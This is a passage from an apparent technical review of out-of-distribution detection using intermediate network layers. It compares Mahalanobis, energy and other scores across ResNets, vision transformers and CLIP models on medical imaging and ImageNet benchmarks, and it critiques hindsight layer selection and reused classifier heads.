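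Sharing one covariance matrix between all classes makes the estimate more stable but ignores differences in shape between the classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a separate matrix for each class at a layer with 1,664 features, but a shared matrix can use all 50,000 images. A diagonal matrix, which keeps only the variance of each feature, is much easier to estimate but ignores correlations. Suppose two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and an input lies 1.5 above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other. The squared distance is 45 with the full matrix but only 4.5 with the diagonal one, which is below the threshold of about 6.

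Gomes and colleagues used a diagonal matrix at every layer. Maciejewski and colleagues compared full, shared and diagonal matrices, and plain Euclidean distance, on features from a ResNet-101 and a DenseNet-169. None was best on every dataset, and the simpler distances sometimes performed best.

Poor covariance estimates can affect comparisons between layers. MIDOG, the tissue-slide benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD*, has only 2,328 ID image crops, about 80% of them for training. The penultimate layer of its ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than the number of training crops, so its covariance matrix is singular. Earlier stages have fewer features. Some of the ensemble's advantage over the penultimate layer on MIDOG could therefore come from better covariance estimates rather than from information that the penultimate layer lacks.

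### From medical images to ImageNet

In September 2026, Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors, including their own method, PRISM. The table gives the AUROC of the ensemble and of the Mahalanobis score on the penultimate layer, averaged over each benchmark's OOD data.

| ID data | Network | Ensemble | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, tissue slides | ResNet-50 | 96.87% | 78.14% |
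| PhaKIR, surgical video | ResNet-18 | 98.49% | 73.66% |
| OASIS-3, brain scans | R(2+1)D | 99.89% | 98.73% |
| ICONIC-444, industrial inspection | ResNet-18 | 93.81% | 95.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.79% | 88.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.24% | 63.83% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 54.41% | 89.83% |
| ImageNet-1K | Swin-T, a transformer | 44.65% | 87.09% |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 68.98% | 86.17% |

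The ensemble averaged 98.41% on the three medical benchmarks, the highest of all the detectors and well above the 83.51% for the penultimate layer. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, it was only slightly better than chance. Even on handwritten digits, which should be easy to reject, its FPR95 was 100%, compared with 0.03% for the penultimate layer alone.

If the ensemble includes the last block, setting all other weights to zero gives the penultimate-layer score, except for the effect of the perturbation. This failure must therefore come from the weights or another tuned part of the method, not from adding layers alone.

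The results on small images are also lower than in 2018. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.4%, while Krumpl and colleagues found 83.4%. Lee and colleagues tuned the ensemble on house numbers, whereas Krumpl and colleagues followed the benchmark's validation procedure. The networks also differed, so the tuning may not explain the whole gap.

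### How the weights change with the calibration data

To test sensitivity to tuning, Krumpl and colleagues fitted weights for the four main stages of a ResNet using one OOD dataset at a time, then measured the average FPR95 over all the OOD datasets in the same benchmark. They did this for MIDOG, PhaKIR and ImageNet-1K.

The regression gave more weight to early layers for some MIDOG data, intermediate layers for some PhaKIR data, and deeper layers for ImageNet-1K. The weights also differed between SSB-Hard and NINCO, two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. Choosing a calibration set from the right field is therefore not enough to determine the weights.

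Krumpl and colleagues conclude from the test that weights tuned on one kind of OOD data may not work for others. The error rates are better evidence than the changes in the weights, which would be weak evidence alone because weight can shift between correlated layers without changing the total score. Each calibration used a single OOD dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a varied mixture would give more stable weights.

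### Why the medical scores need caution

*OpenMIBOOD* also ranked the ensemble first. The ensemble's average AUROC on near-OOD data was 96.14%, compared with 80.74% for the next best of the 24 detectors. However, *OpenMIBOOD* marks the ensemble's results as "potentially misleading". It argues that the ensemble mainly detects changes in image appearance, such as those from a different scanner, rather than new medical content.

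The evidence comes from MIDOG, whose ID images show one type of tumour, scanned on one device. The ensemble almost perfectly separated these images from domain 6a, which differs in tumour type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on domain 5, which has a different tumour type but the same species, scanner and institution. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes the difference to the early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours.

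The benchmark's averages show the same pattern. The ensemble's AUROC was 99.19% for images that differ from the ID data mainly in the scanner. It was 91.84% for the near-OOD images with other tumour types, even though most of those also came from a different scanner or had different staining. The penultimate layer alone scored 58.60% and 63.21% on these two groups.

The ensemble may still detect some new content. Five of the seven near-OOD domains in MIDOG have a visible change in scanner or staining, while domains 5 and 7 do not. If 91.84% is the plain average across all seven, then domains 5 and 7 average at least 71%, even if the ensemble scored 100% on the other five.

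*OpenMIBOOD* argues that detecting a new scanner can be useful in itself, because a classifier trained on few images may perform poorly on the new scanner's images. But the 96.14% result could mislead a hospital that wants to detect unfamiliar diseases.

Another reason for caution is that *OpenMIBOOD* tuned the detectors on validation images from all the near-OOD datasets in each benchmark, so the ensemble's weights reflect the same kinds of novelty as the test. Krumpl and colleagues also note that the ensemble is the only detector in their comparison that needs real OOD data for calibration.

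The ensemble also detects some changes in appearance poorly. In PhaKIR, its AUROC was 97.11% for near-OOD images from other operations but only 65.05% for familiar instruments seen through smoke. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that the network hardly encodes smoke that lies away from the instruments. Average pooling would further weaken the signal from a small patch of smoke, and the weights had been tuned to detect other operations, not smoke.

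## Which depth detects which kind of novelty

Early layers tend to be better at detecting changes in texture, noise and image acquisition, and later layers at detecting unfamiliar objects and structures. There are clear exceptions, and much of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the OOD data.

### Chest X-rays with artificial marks

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the Mahalanobis score after every module of a ResNet18 and a VGG16. A module is a single operation, such as a convolution, normalization, pooling or ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). At each module, they average-pooled the feature maps and used a separate covariance matrix for each class. The images came from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays.

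In the first experiment, a ResNet18 learned to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs. The OOD images were held-out X-rays with a grey square added at a random position, so they differed from the ID test images only in the square. The squares covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image, and the larger ones were easier to detect. Detection worked best in earlier layers and poorly at the last hidden layer. Detection was generally better after a ReLU than after the convolution and normalization before it.

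When Anthony and Kamnitsas replaced the square with a white ring, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. They then fitted layer weights to each shape, and the best weights for one made the other harder to detect. Squares and rings are both simple marks on otherwise familiar images, so even closely related kinds of novelty can be easiest to detect at different layers.

### Pacemakers and unseen sex

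For a more realistic test, they hand-labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays for the presence of a pacemaker or other support device. They trained networks to recognize fluid around the lungs in X-rays without devices and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD data. In a second task, the training images came only from men and the OOD images from women. The table gives the average AUROC over five splits of the data.

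| Detector | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Layers summed with equal weights | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best module, chosen with hindsight | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

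The last hidden layer was only slightly better than chance, and leaving it out of the sum improved every result. The sum uses raw distances, so a layer whose scores vary widely can dominate the others. This may be why removing one layer raised the AUROC for pacemakers on ResNet18 by almost seven points.

The result is evidence against using the last hidden layer, but it doesn't favour shallow layers, because the best modules were not early ones. In ResNet18, they were module 51 for pacemakers and module 44 for unseen sex, and a standard ResNet18 has about 60 to 70 modules.

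In VGG16, the best modules were 40 for pacemakers and 43 for unseen sex, the reverse of the order in ResNet18. The two peaks are also only about one layer apart in VGG16, where a convolution with its normalization and ReLU takes up three modules, and about one block apart in ResNet18, where a typical block takes up seven. These results are therefore weak evidence that pacemakers and unseen sex are best detected at different depths.

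### One detector for each part of the network

Anthony and Kamnitsas concluded that a system should have several detectors at different depths. Their multi-branch detector divides the network into four branches at the points where the feature maps shrink. A branch's score is the sum of its modules' scores, after each is standardized on the training images.

For pacemakers on ResNet18, the four branches had AUROCs of 61.9%, 66.2%, 69.6% and 76.1%, and the last branch slightly outperformed the best single module. The third branch was best for unseen sex, but only by a small margin. In a version that also perturbed the images, it scored 72.1% and the fourth branch 71.4%. On VGG16, the fourth branch was best for both tasks. The artificial squares, which were detected best in other branches, are therefore stronger evidence for using detectors at very different depths than the two real tasks are.

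The unsolved problem is how to set the four detectors' thresholds. The combined system rejects an image if any detector does, so false alarms accumulate. If each detector rejects 5% of ID images and their errors are independent, the system rejects $1-0.95^4$, or about 18.5%, of them. To keep the total at 5%, each detector could reject only about 1.3%.

Stricter thresholds make each detector less sensitive. Suppose all scores are Gaussian, and a new kind of image raises one detector's score by two standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. That detector catches 64% of the new images at a 5% false alarm rate but only 41% at 1.3%. Real detectors' scores are correlated, so the loss would usually be smaller. Held-out ID images can be used to measure the combined false alarm rate, but not to choose which detector should get a looser threshold, because that depends on what kind of novelty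 appears later.

Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided this problem by searching for the thresholds that worked best on the pacemaker and unseen-sex tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. On both tasks together, the multi-branch detector reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum with optimized weights. They describe this as a theoretically attainable upper bound and leave methods for setting the thresholds to future research.

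### New classes compared with damaged images

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tested new classes and changed appearance on the same kind of network. They negated the energy score, so that high values suggest an OOD image, and computed it from each layer's features as well as from the logits.

For each OOD dataset, the best hidden layer is the one with the highest AUROC. The table gives the results for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last row is the average over 19 ways of damaging CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, noise and fog.

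| OOD data | Logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| TinyImageNet, near-OOD | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Scenes, far-OOD | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Textures, far-OOD | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| House numbers, far-OOD | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits, far-OOD | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The gain was largest for damaged images. The AUROC rose from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 57.5% to 91.0% for changed colour saturation. Guglielmo and Masana found that the first layers seemed good candidates for detecting such damage, while the best layers for detecting new classes were mostly towards the end of the network.

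Hidden layers helped less reliably with near-OOD data than with far-OOD data. Across three network designs and four training sets, the best hidden layer beat the logits in ten of twelve far-OOD comparisons but only six of twelve near-OOD comparisons. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer had an AUROC of 71.6% on near-OOD data, compared with 80.9% for the logits. In the same design trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the best hidden layer beat the logits on near-OOD data but was about 15 points worse on far-OOD data.

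One way to avoid choosing a layer is to collect the energies of all layers into one vector and measure how unusual that vector is. With the Mahalanobis distance, this worked better than the logits on digits, house numbers and textures, but the AUROC was only 63.7% on scenes and 66.5% on near-OOD data. A nearest-neighbour distance was more consistent but still worse than the logits on average.

### Training every layer to separate outliers

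Guglielmo and Masana's other proposal changes how the network is trained. Besides the usual classification loss, it adds a penalty at every hidden convolutional layer when an ID image has an energy above −25 or an outlier image, taken from ImageNet, has an energy below −7. The method therefore requires OOD examples during training. The hidden layers' energies become more useful because the network learns to separate ID images from outliers at each layer.

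| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training, logits | Ordinary training, best hidden layer | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD AUROC | 84.9% | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classification accuracy | 82.3% | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD AUROC | 67.9% | 87.0% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification accuracy | 54.8% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

The improvement on far-OOD data came with a drop of four to five points in classification accuracy. Guglielmo and Masana left out near-OOD results because one of the near-OOD datasets, TinyImageNet, comes from ImageNet. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, training with outliers did worse than the ordinary logits for JPEG compression and three kinds of blur. Its average AUROC was 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for the best hidden layer.

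### How hindsight inflates the results

A deployed detector can't use the best layer for each OOD dataset. Suppose one layer has an AUROC of 90% on pacemakers and 60% on scanner changes, and another has the reverse. Choosing the better layer for each with hindsight gives an average of 90%, but using either layer for both gives 75%.

Guglielmo and Masana also chose the direction of the score with hindsight. OOD images had lower energies than ID images in some layers, so they treated low energy as the sign of novelty in those layers. This turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%, but a developer without OOD examples wouldn't know which direction to use.

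Chance adds a smaller error. If 60 layers carry no information and their results are independent, an AUROC measured on 100 ID and 100 OOD images varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The highest of the 60 AUROCs would average about 59%, or 60% if one can also choose whether high or low scores indicate OOD images. With 1,000 images in each group, the highest would average about 53%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise from 57.1% to 75.1% for pacemakers. The 75.1% shows that the network contains useful information, but a developer shouldn't expect that performance from a layer chosen without pacemaker images.

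### Adding earlier layers step by step

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed sets of layers, which avoids choosing a different layer for each OOD dataset. Its detector divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. A new image's score is the number of monitored features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

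Yahiaoui and colleagues started with features from the penultimate layer, then added convolutional layers, working backwards from the end of the network. For each feature map in a convolutional layer, the detector takes the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions with a positive value.

| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
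|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Plus last 1 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Plus last 2 | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Plus last 3 | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| Plus last 4 | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Far-OOD detection improved up to the third or fourth added layer. Near-OOD detection hardly changed on CIFAR-10, where the differences were about as large as the spread between runs, and got worse on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images share their small-scale statistics with the training images, so the shallower features add noise.

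The scoring method could also contribute, because it counts every feature equally. A convolutional layer with 512 feature maps adds 1,536 features to the penultimate layer's 512, which could dilute useful signals from the penultimate layer, as can happen in an equal-weight sum of many layers. Another possible factor is that the convolutional layers keep information that average pooling discards, such as the highest value in each map. The choice of statistic can produce the same tradeoff as the choice of depth. When Yahiaoui and colleagues monitored only the share of positive positions, the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.8%, but the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 72.1%.

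### Why depth and the type of change are related

An early unit responds to a small patch of the image. After two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters, for example, each value depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Such a unit can detect an edge, a texture or the grain of the noise, but not a whole dog. Each further convolution widens the patch, so deeper units can respond to object parts and then to whole objects.

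A new scanner or added noise changes these small patches across the entire image. The changes shift a feature map's values in the same direction at many positions, so they survive average pooling. Later layers can suppress the same changes because the network is trained to give a sharp and a noisy photograph the same label, and compression removes variation that doesn't help predict that label.

A new kind of object, by contrast, may look unusual only in later layers, where the network combines simple features into larger structures. An unfamiliar animal has fur, edges and shadows like those of the training animals, so its early features can look ordinary.

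In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They rewrote the features of several layers as combinations of a few active patterns and had a vision-language model describe each pattern. The descriptions tended to be more abstract for later layers. Textures and damaged ImageNet images were easier to detect in earlier layers, and the new classes in the near-OOD dataset NINCO were easiest to detect at the final layer.

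When adapting a network to new data, the best layer to retrain also depends on how the data have changed. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one part of a network at a time on a small amount of new data. Retraining the first block worked best for damaged images, a middle block for new subgroups of familiar classes, and the last layer for changed labels. On tissue images from a new hospital, updating only the first layer of a transformer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for updating the last three blocks. On satellite images from other regions and years, updating the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 36.0% for the first layer.

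In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020), Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues found the same for brain scans from six sources. Retraining the first layers worked better than retraining the last ones in almost all their comparisons. *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation* (2021) suggests this is because scanners mostly change an image's brightness profile and leave the large structures similar.

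These experiments show where a network is easiest to repair, but a change may be easier to detect at a different layer. A change that enters at the first layer can alter the features of every later layer. Retraining the first layer would correct them all, even if the change were easier to detect at a later layer.

The best depth also doesn't depend only on whether the classes are new. ImageNet-R shows familiar classes as paintings, toys and other renditions, yet Karmacharya and colleagues detected it best at the final layer. The women's X-rays had the same diagnostic classes as the men's, and late layers also detected them best. A rendition or a different body shape changes large structures as well as small patches, so the scale of the change may predict the best depth better than whether the classes are new or only their appearance has changed.

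### When a shallow detector flags harmless differences

A shallow detector can separate two datasets almost perfectly because of a difference that doesn't matter to its users. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, half of them on a new scanner, and the classifier works equally well on both scanners. Ten of the images, five from each scanner, show a disease absent from the training data. A detector that responds only to the scanner might flag all 500 images from the new one and 25 from the old one. Only about five of those 525 images would show the disease, and the detector would miss most of the five diseased images from the old scanner.

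Flagging such images can lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions. If a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images and the detector removes 20 of the correctly classified ones, accuracy on the other 80 falls to 87.5%. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that detectors based on internal features find OOD images better than those based on the classifier's confidence, but are worse at predicting which images the classifier will get wrong, and that using them can therefore reduce accuracy.

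New classes are also harder to detect when every image has changed in appearance. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee and colleagues studied streams in which familiar and unfamiliar objects undergo the same shift, such as a change in weather. Detectors that relied on the training distribution fell to around chance. A layer that responds strongly to the weather would place both groups far from the training data.

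Researchers disagree about whether detectors should respond to such changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many applications may benefit more from a classifier that copes with mild changes than from a detector that flags them. *OpenMIBOOD* defends detecting images from new scanners and argues that medical benchmarks should measure how well detectors separate familiar images from those with a changed appearance.

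Which depth detects a change depends partly on the size of the change. *OpenMIBOOD* cites a review noting that a classifier trained on X-rays might still work on low-contrast X-rays but would probably do much worse on CT scans. The diagnostic classes could be the same for both. A shallow detector might flag both kinds of image, and you couldn't tell from its score which ones the classifier could still handle.

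## How the best layer differs between architectures and pretraining methods

The best layer also varies between networks tested on the same OOD data. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) scored the layers of seven backbone families. For most, the best single layer was at or near the end of the network. Averaging scores across several layers helped some CLIP models a lot but barely helped supervised vision transformers. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because they applied each network's final head to features from its earlier layers.

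### Seven families of backbone

The seven families differ mainly in how they learn. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also learn from images and text. DINOv2, MoCo-v3 and MAE learn from images without labels, and supervised vision transformers learn from class labels. The ID data came from ImageNet-1K, and the OOD data were nature photographs, textures and two collections of scenes.

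For networks with a classifier, the score was the highest softmax probability. For image-text models, it was Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $I_\ell(x)$ is the image's vector from layer $\ell$ and $t_j$ is the text vector for class $j$, the score is

$$S_\ell(x)=\max_j\frac{\exp(\cos(I_\ell(x),t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(I_\ell(x),t_k)/\tau)},$$

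where $\tau$ is a temperature. A low score suggests an OOD image.

The final layer usually performed best, with a few exceptions. DINOv2 had a lower FPR95 at layer 3 than at the final layer, and a CLIP ResNet-50 did better at some early layers. Middle layers of MAE and MoCo-v3 were only slightly better than the final layer.

De la Jara and colleagues then averaged the scores of every possible subset of layers that included the final one.

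| Backbone | Training data | Effect of averaging layers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller models | Images and captions | FPR95 falls consistently |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images and captions | FPR95 rises when many layers are averaged |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | FPR95 rises when many layers are averaged |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | Some improvement, but less reliable |
| DINOv2 | Images only | Some improvement, but less reliable |
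| MoCo-v3, MAE | Images only | Moderate improvement |
| Supervised ViT | Labelled images | Minimal change |

The paper is inconsistent about MAE. Its main text reports that combining layers improves results moderately, but an appendix lists MAE and DINOv2 as models where it helps little or even hurts.

The gains from averaging also vary within the CLIP family. With layers chosen by a rule that needs only ID images, average FPR95 fell by 16.6 percentage points in ViT-B/32, 11.6 in ViT-B/16 and 3.6 in a large ResNet, but by less than 0.1 in ViT-L/14. Image-text pretraining alone therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging helps. Network size may not fully explain the contrast either, because the paper attributes the small gain in ViT-L/14 partly to a temperature of 0.01, whereas its main experiments used 1.

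### Similarity, agreement and entropy

To explain these differences, De la Jara and colleagues compared the layers of each network in three ways.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how similar two layers' features are by finding the main directions in each layer's features and computing how strongly those directions correlate. In CLIP, this similarity fell sharply as the distance between layers grew. It fell more slowly in supervised networks, so their layers are more redundant than CLIP's.

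They also counted how often two layers gave an image the same top class. In the smaller CLIP transformers, broad ranges of layers agreed. Agreement was lower in ViT-L/14, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, and in supervised networks and MoCo-v3 it was mostly confined to nearby layers.

The third measure was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when all classes get nearly the same probability. In supervised networks and MAE, it stayed high through the early layers and dropped sharply near the end. In CLIP it changed gradually, and in SigLIP 2 it stayed high throughout.

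The paper concludes that averaging works best when layers contain different information but make compatible predictions. To see why different information helps, suppose two layers each separate the average ID and OOD scores by one standard deviation, and all scores are Gaussian. Each layer alone has an AUROC of 76%. If the layers' errors are independent, their average has an AUROC of 84%, because averaging reduces the spread of the scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the AUROC is only 77%.

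An appendix states that averaging makes the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores larger than the gap at any single layer. This can't be true, because the average of several gaps never exceeds the largest of them. The proof also assumes that the layers' scores aren't positively correlated, citing the SVCCA results. But SVCCA compares features, and layers with dissimilar features can still have positively correlated scores.

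The temperature used in MCM may also distort the entropy comparison. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1, MCM can't give any of 1,000 classes a probability above about 0.7%. If the entropy measurements used that temperature, high entropy in an image-text model may come from this limit rather than from a lack of information in the features.

### The mismatched head

A head learns its weights from the final layer's output, so when De la Jara and colleagues applied it to an earlier layer, a poor result could have meant either that the layer lacked useful information or that the information lay along directions the head doesn't use.

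In the two-feature example from earlier sections, the class means at the final layer are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the classifier uses only the first feature. If an earlier layer holds the same two features in the opposite order, the mean of the first class there is $(0,1)$, and the novel point A is at $(4,1)$ instead of $(1,4)$.

| Input | Final layer, head's confidence | Earlier layer, same head's confidence | Mahalanobis score at either layer |
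|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of first class | 99.97% | 50% | 0 |
| Point A | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 16 |

With the reused head, a typical input looks more out-of-distribution than point A. Swapping two features doesn't change the Mahalanobis score, because the swap is an invertible linear transformation and the detector re-estimates the class means and covariance matrix at each layer.

The layers of supervised networks may hold much the same information in different directions. This would explain why their features are similar according to SVCCA, yet the layers often disagree about the top class when they share a head. SVCCA can match directions even after a linear transformation has moved them.

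Nearest-neighbour classification, which compares features with labelled examples from the same layer, adds indirect evidence. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) used it to classify individual image patches. In a supervised ViT, performance levelled off around the eighth of twelve layers and dropped slightly in the last two. Information about object classes was therefore available well before the end of the network, where De la Jara and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply. The two studies used different data, and the first classified patches rather than whole images.

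The self-supervised networks DINOv2, MoCo-v3 and MAE learn without class labels, so they need additional training to produce a classifier. Their results may depend on that training as well as on the pretraining method.

The mismatch is worse in CLIP's ResNets. Their earlier layers have a different number of features from the final one, so De la Jara and colleagues inserted a linear projection with random weights. This approximately preserves distances between images but doesn't align their features with the text vectors. Averaging still lowered FPR95, so these scores contain some useful signal, but they don't measure how well an early ResNet layer would detect OOD images with a detector fitted to it.

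### What a layer's vector contains

Residual connections, also called skip connections, make it more reasonable to reuse a head in a transformer than the two-feature example suggests. Each block's output is its input plus an update:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h_L=h_0+\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The final vector is the sum of the initial vector and the updates from all the blocks. Every block's output has the same number of features, and anything an early block adds keeps its direction unless a later block cancels it.

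Later updates can still make early information hard to use. If an early update has length 1 and the later ones sum to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, then after the total is scaled to length 1, the early update accounts for only about 1% of the squared length. A fixed head's output may barely depend on it, but a Mahalanobis score can weight it heavily if ID images vary little along that direction.

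The component used within a block also matters. *Layer by layer, module by module* compared probes on the components of an ImageNet-trained ViT. On images with strong shifts, the feedforward activations gave the best results in intermediate layers but much worse results near the end, while the block's output gave more stable results. The paper suggests that this stability comes from the residual connections, which carry information forward from earlier layers.

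In a ResNet, the vectors change more abruptly. Each new stage shrinks the feature maps and usually increases their number, and the skip connection at that point includes a learned projection. Layers from different stages therefore usually differ in their number of features as well as their depth, which affects how reliably a detector can estimate the covariance. Most vision transformers keep the same number of features throughout.

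With transformers, the choice is instead between the class token and the average of the patch tokens. The class token starts as the same vector for every image and collects information from the patches block by block. At an early layer, it may contain little information about the image even when the patch tokens already encode an unusual texture. Averaging the patch tokens captures a texture that covers the whole image but, like average pooling, dilutes a small defect. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, and a ViT-B/32 divides it into 49 larger ones.

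Patch size may even change which layers are useful. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) used test labels to find the best subset of CLIP layers for each image, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The selected layers were often early or intermediate in ViT-B/16, especially for textures, but mostly late in ViT-B/32. Depth and pretraining method can't explain the difference, because the two networks share both.

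### Evidence without the final head

No published study seems to have fitted a Mahalanobis score separately at each layer of these seven families. Several narrower studies do not reuse the head, but they use different scores and different definitions of novelty.

Guglielmo and Masana computed the energy score directly from hidden activations. The table gives AUROCs for networks with ImageNet-1K as ID data.

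| Network | Near-OOD, logits | Near-OOD, best hidden layer | Far-OOD, logits | Far-OOD, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7, convolutional | 65.2% | 85.2% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 88.4% |

Here a hidden layer of the ViT beats the output by about ten points, although averaging layers hardly helped supervised ViTs in the seven-family study. Choosing the best layer in hindsight inflates these results too, and the advantage disappeared for near-OOD data on the three smaller training sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ViT's AUROC was 90.9% for the logits and 79.4% for the best hidden layer. Energy isn't a fitted score either, so these results don't show how the layers would compare with the Mahalanobis distance as the score.

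Karmacharya and colleagues fit a new representation at several layers of a ViT. Their results support using late layers when the OOD images show new classes, but not when they show textures.

For DINO models, the closest evidence comes from industrial inspection, where a detector must find defects in products after seeing few or no normal examples. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compared layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Layer 10 was best overall, with an AUROC of 96.1% for detecting defective images. Layers 9 and 11 were similar, while layers 6 and 12 did worse. *DuoAD* (2026) found that results were stable across combinations of layers from layer 8 onward in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. In *AD-DINOv3* (2025), averaging the outputs of four layers, including the last, raised AUROC by only 1.22 points over the last layer alone.

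These detectors tend to work best with late layers, but not always the last one. Defects are often small, so the best layer has to preserve their position as well as the features needed to recognize them. A detector for new object classes may not need that positional detail.

The nearest-neighbour patch experiment also shows that useful information can appear at different depths depending on the pretraining method. The original DINO behaved much like the supervised ViT and levelled off around layer 8. DINOv2 did worse in the early layers, then overtook both in the last two. For buses, its overlap with the correct image regions rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. MAE did poorly, while SimMIM, which also learns by reconstructing hidden patches, did better than MAE only in the middle layers. This was a classification task, so the best depths for OOD detection may differ.

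In convolutional networks, two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well shallow layers distinguish CIFAR-10 from house numbers. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared average activations with those of the training data in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The first five layers were enough to reach the best AUROC on house numbers, while CIFAR-100 required more layers. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) estimated the density of the features at different layers. Shallow layers generally worked well but performed poorly for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, while deeper layers didn't have this problem.

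The results may disagree because the scores differ. House numbers are visually simple, so their shallow features may lie in a dense region near the centre of the training features. A density score would then treat them as typical, even if their average activations differ consistently from those of CIFAR-10. A weak result at one layer can therefore be caused by the score rather than the layer, even without a mismatched head.

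### Pretraining and depth

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many pretrained transformers with ImageNet-1K as ID data. It fitted the Mahalanobis score separately for each network, using a version that adjusts the length of the feature vectors. Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K had a lower average FPR95, 35.8% instead of 45.5% for ViT and 35.5% instead of 43.2% for DeiT3, another transformer. Pretraining data can therefore matter a great deal for detection, but the study used only one feature vector per network, so its results don't show whether pretraining data changes the best layer.

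Janiak and colleagues also recalculated the scores using only some directions of the features. One ViT trained on ImageNet-21K detected OOD images best when the scores used mainly the directions with the least variance. Useful information can therefore remain in strongly compressed directions, as in the example of point A.

The length of feature vectors can distort these comparisons. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that length correlates with the Mahalanobis score for both ID and OOD images, and that scaling every vector to length 1, which needs no OOD data, improved detection in 41 of 44 cases. If lengths vary more at some layers than at others, an unscaled score may favour the wrong layer.

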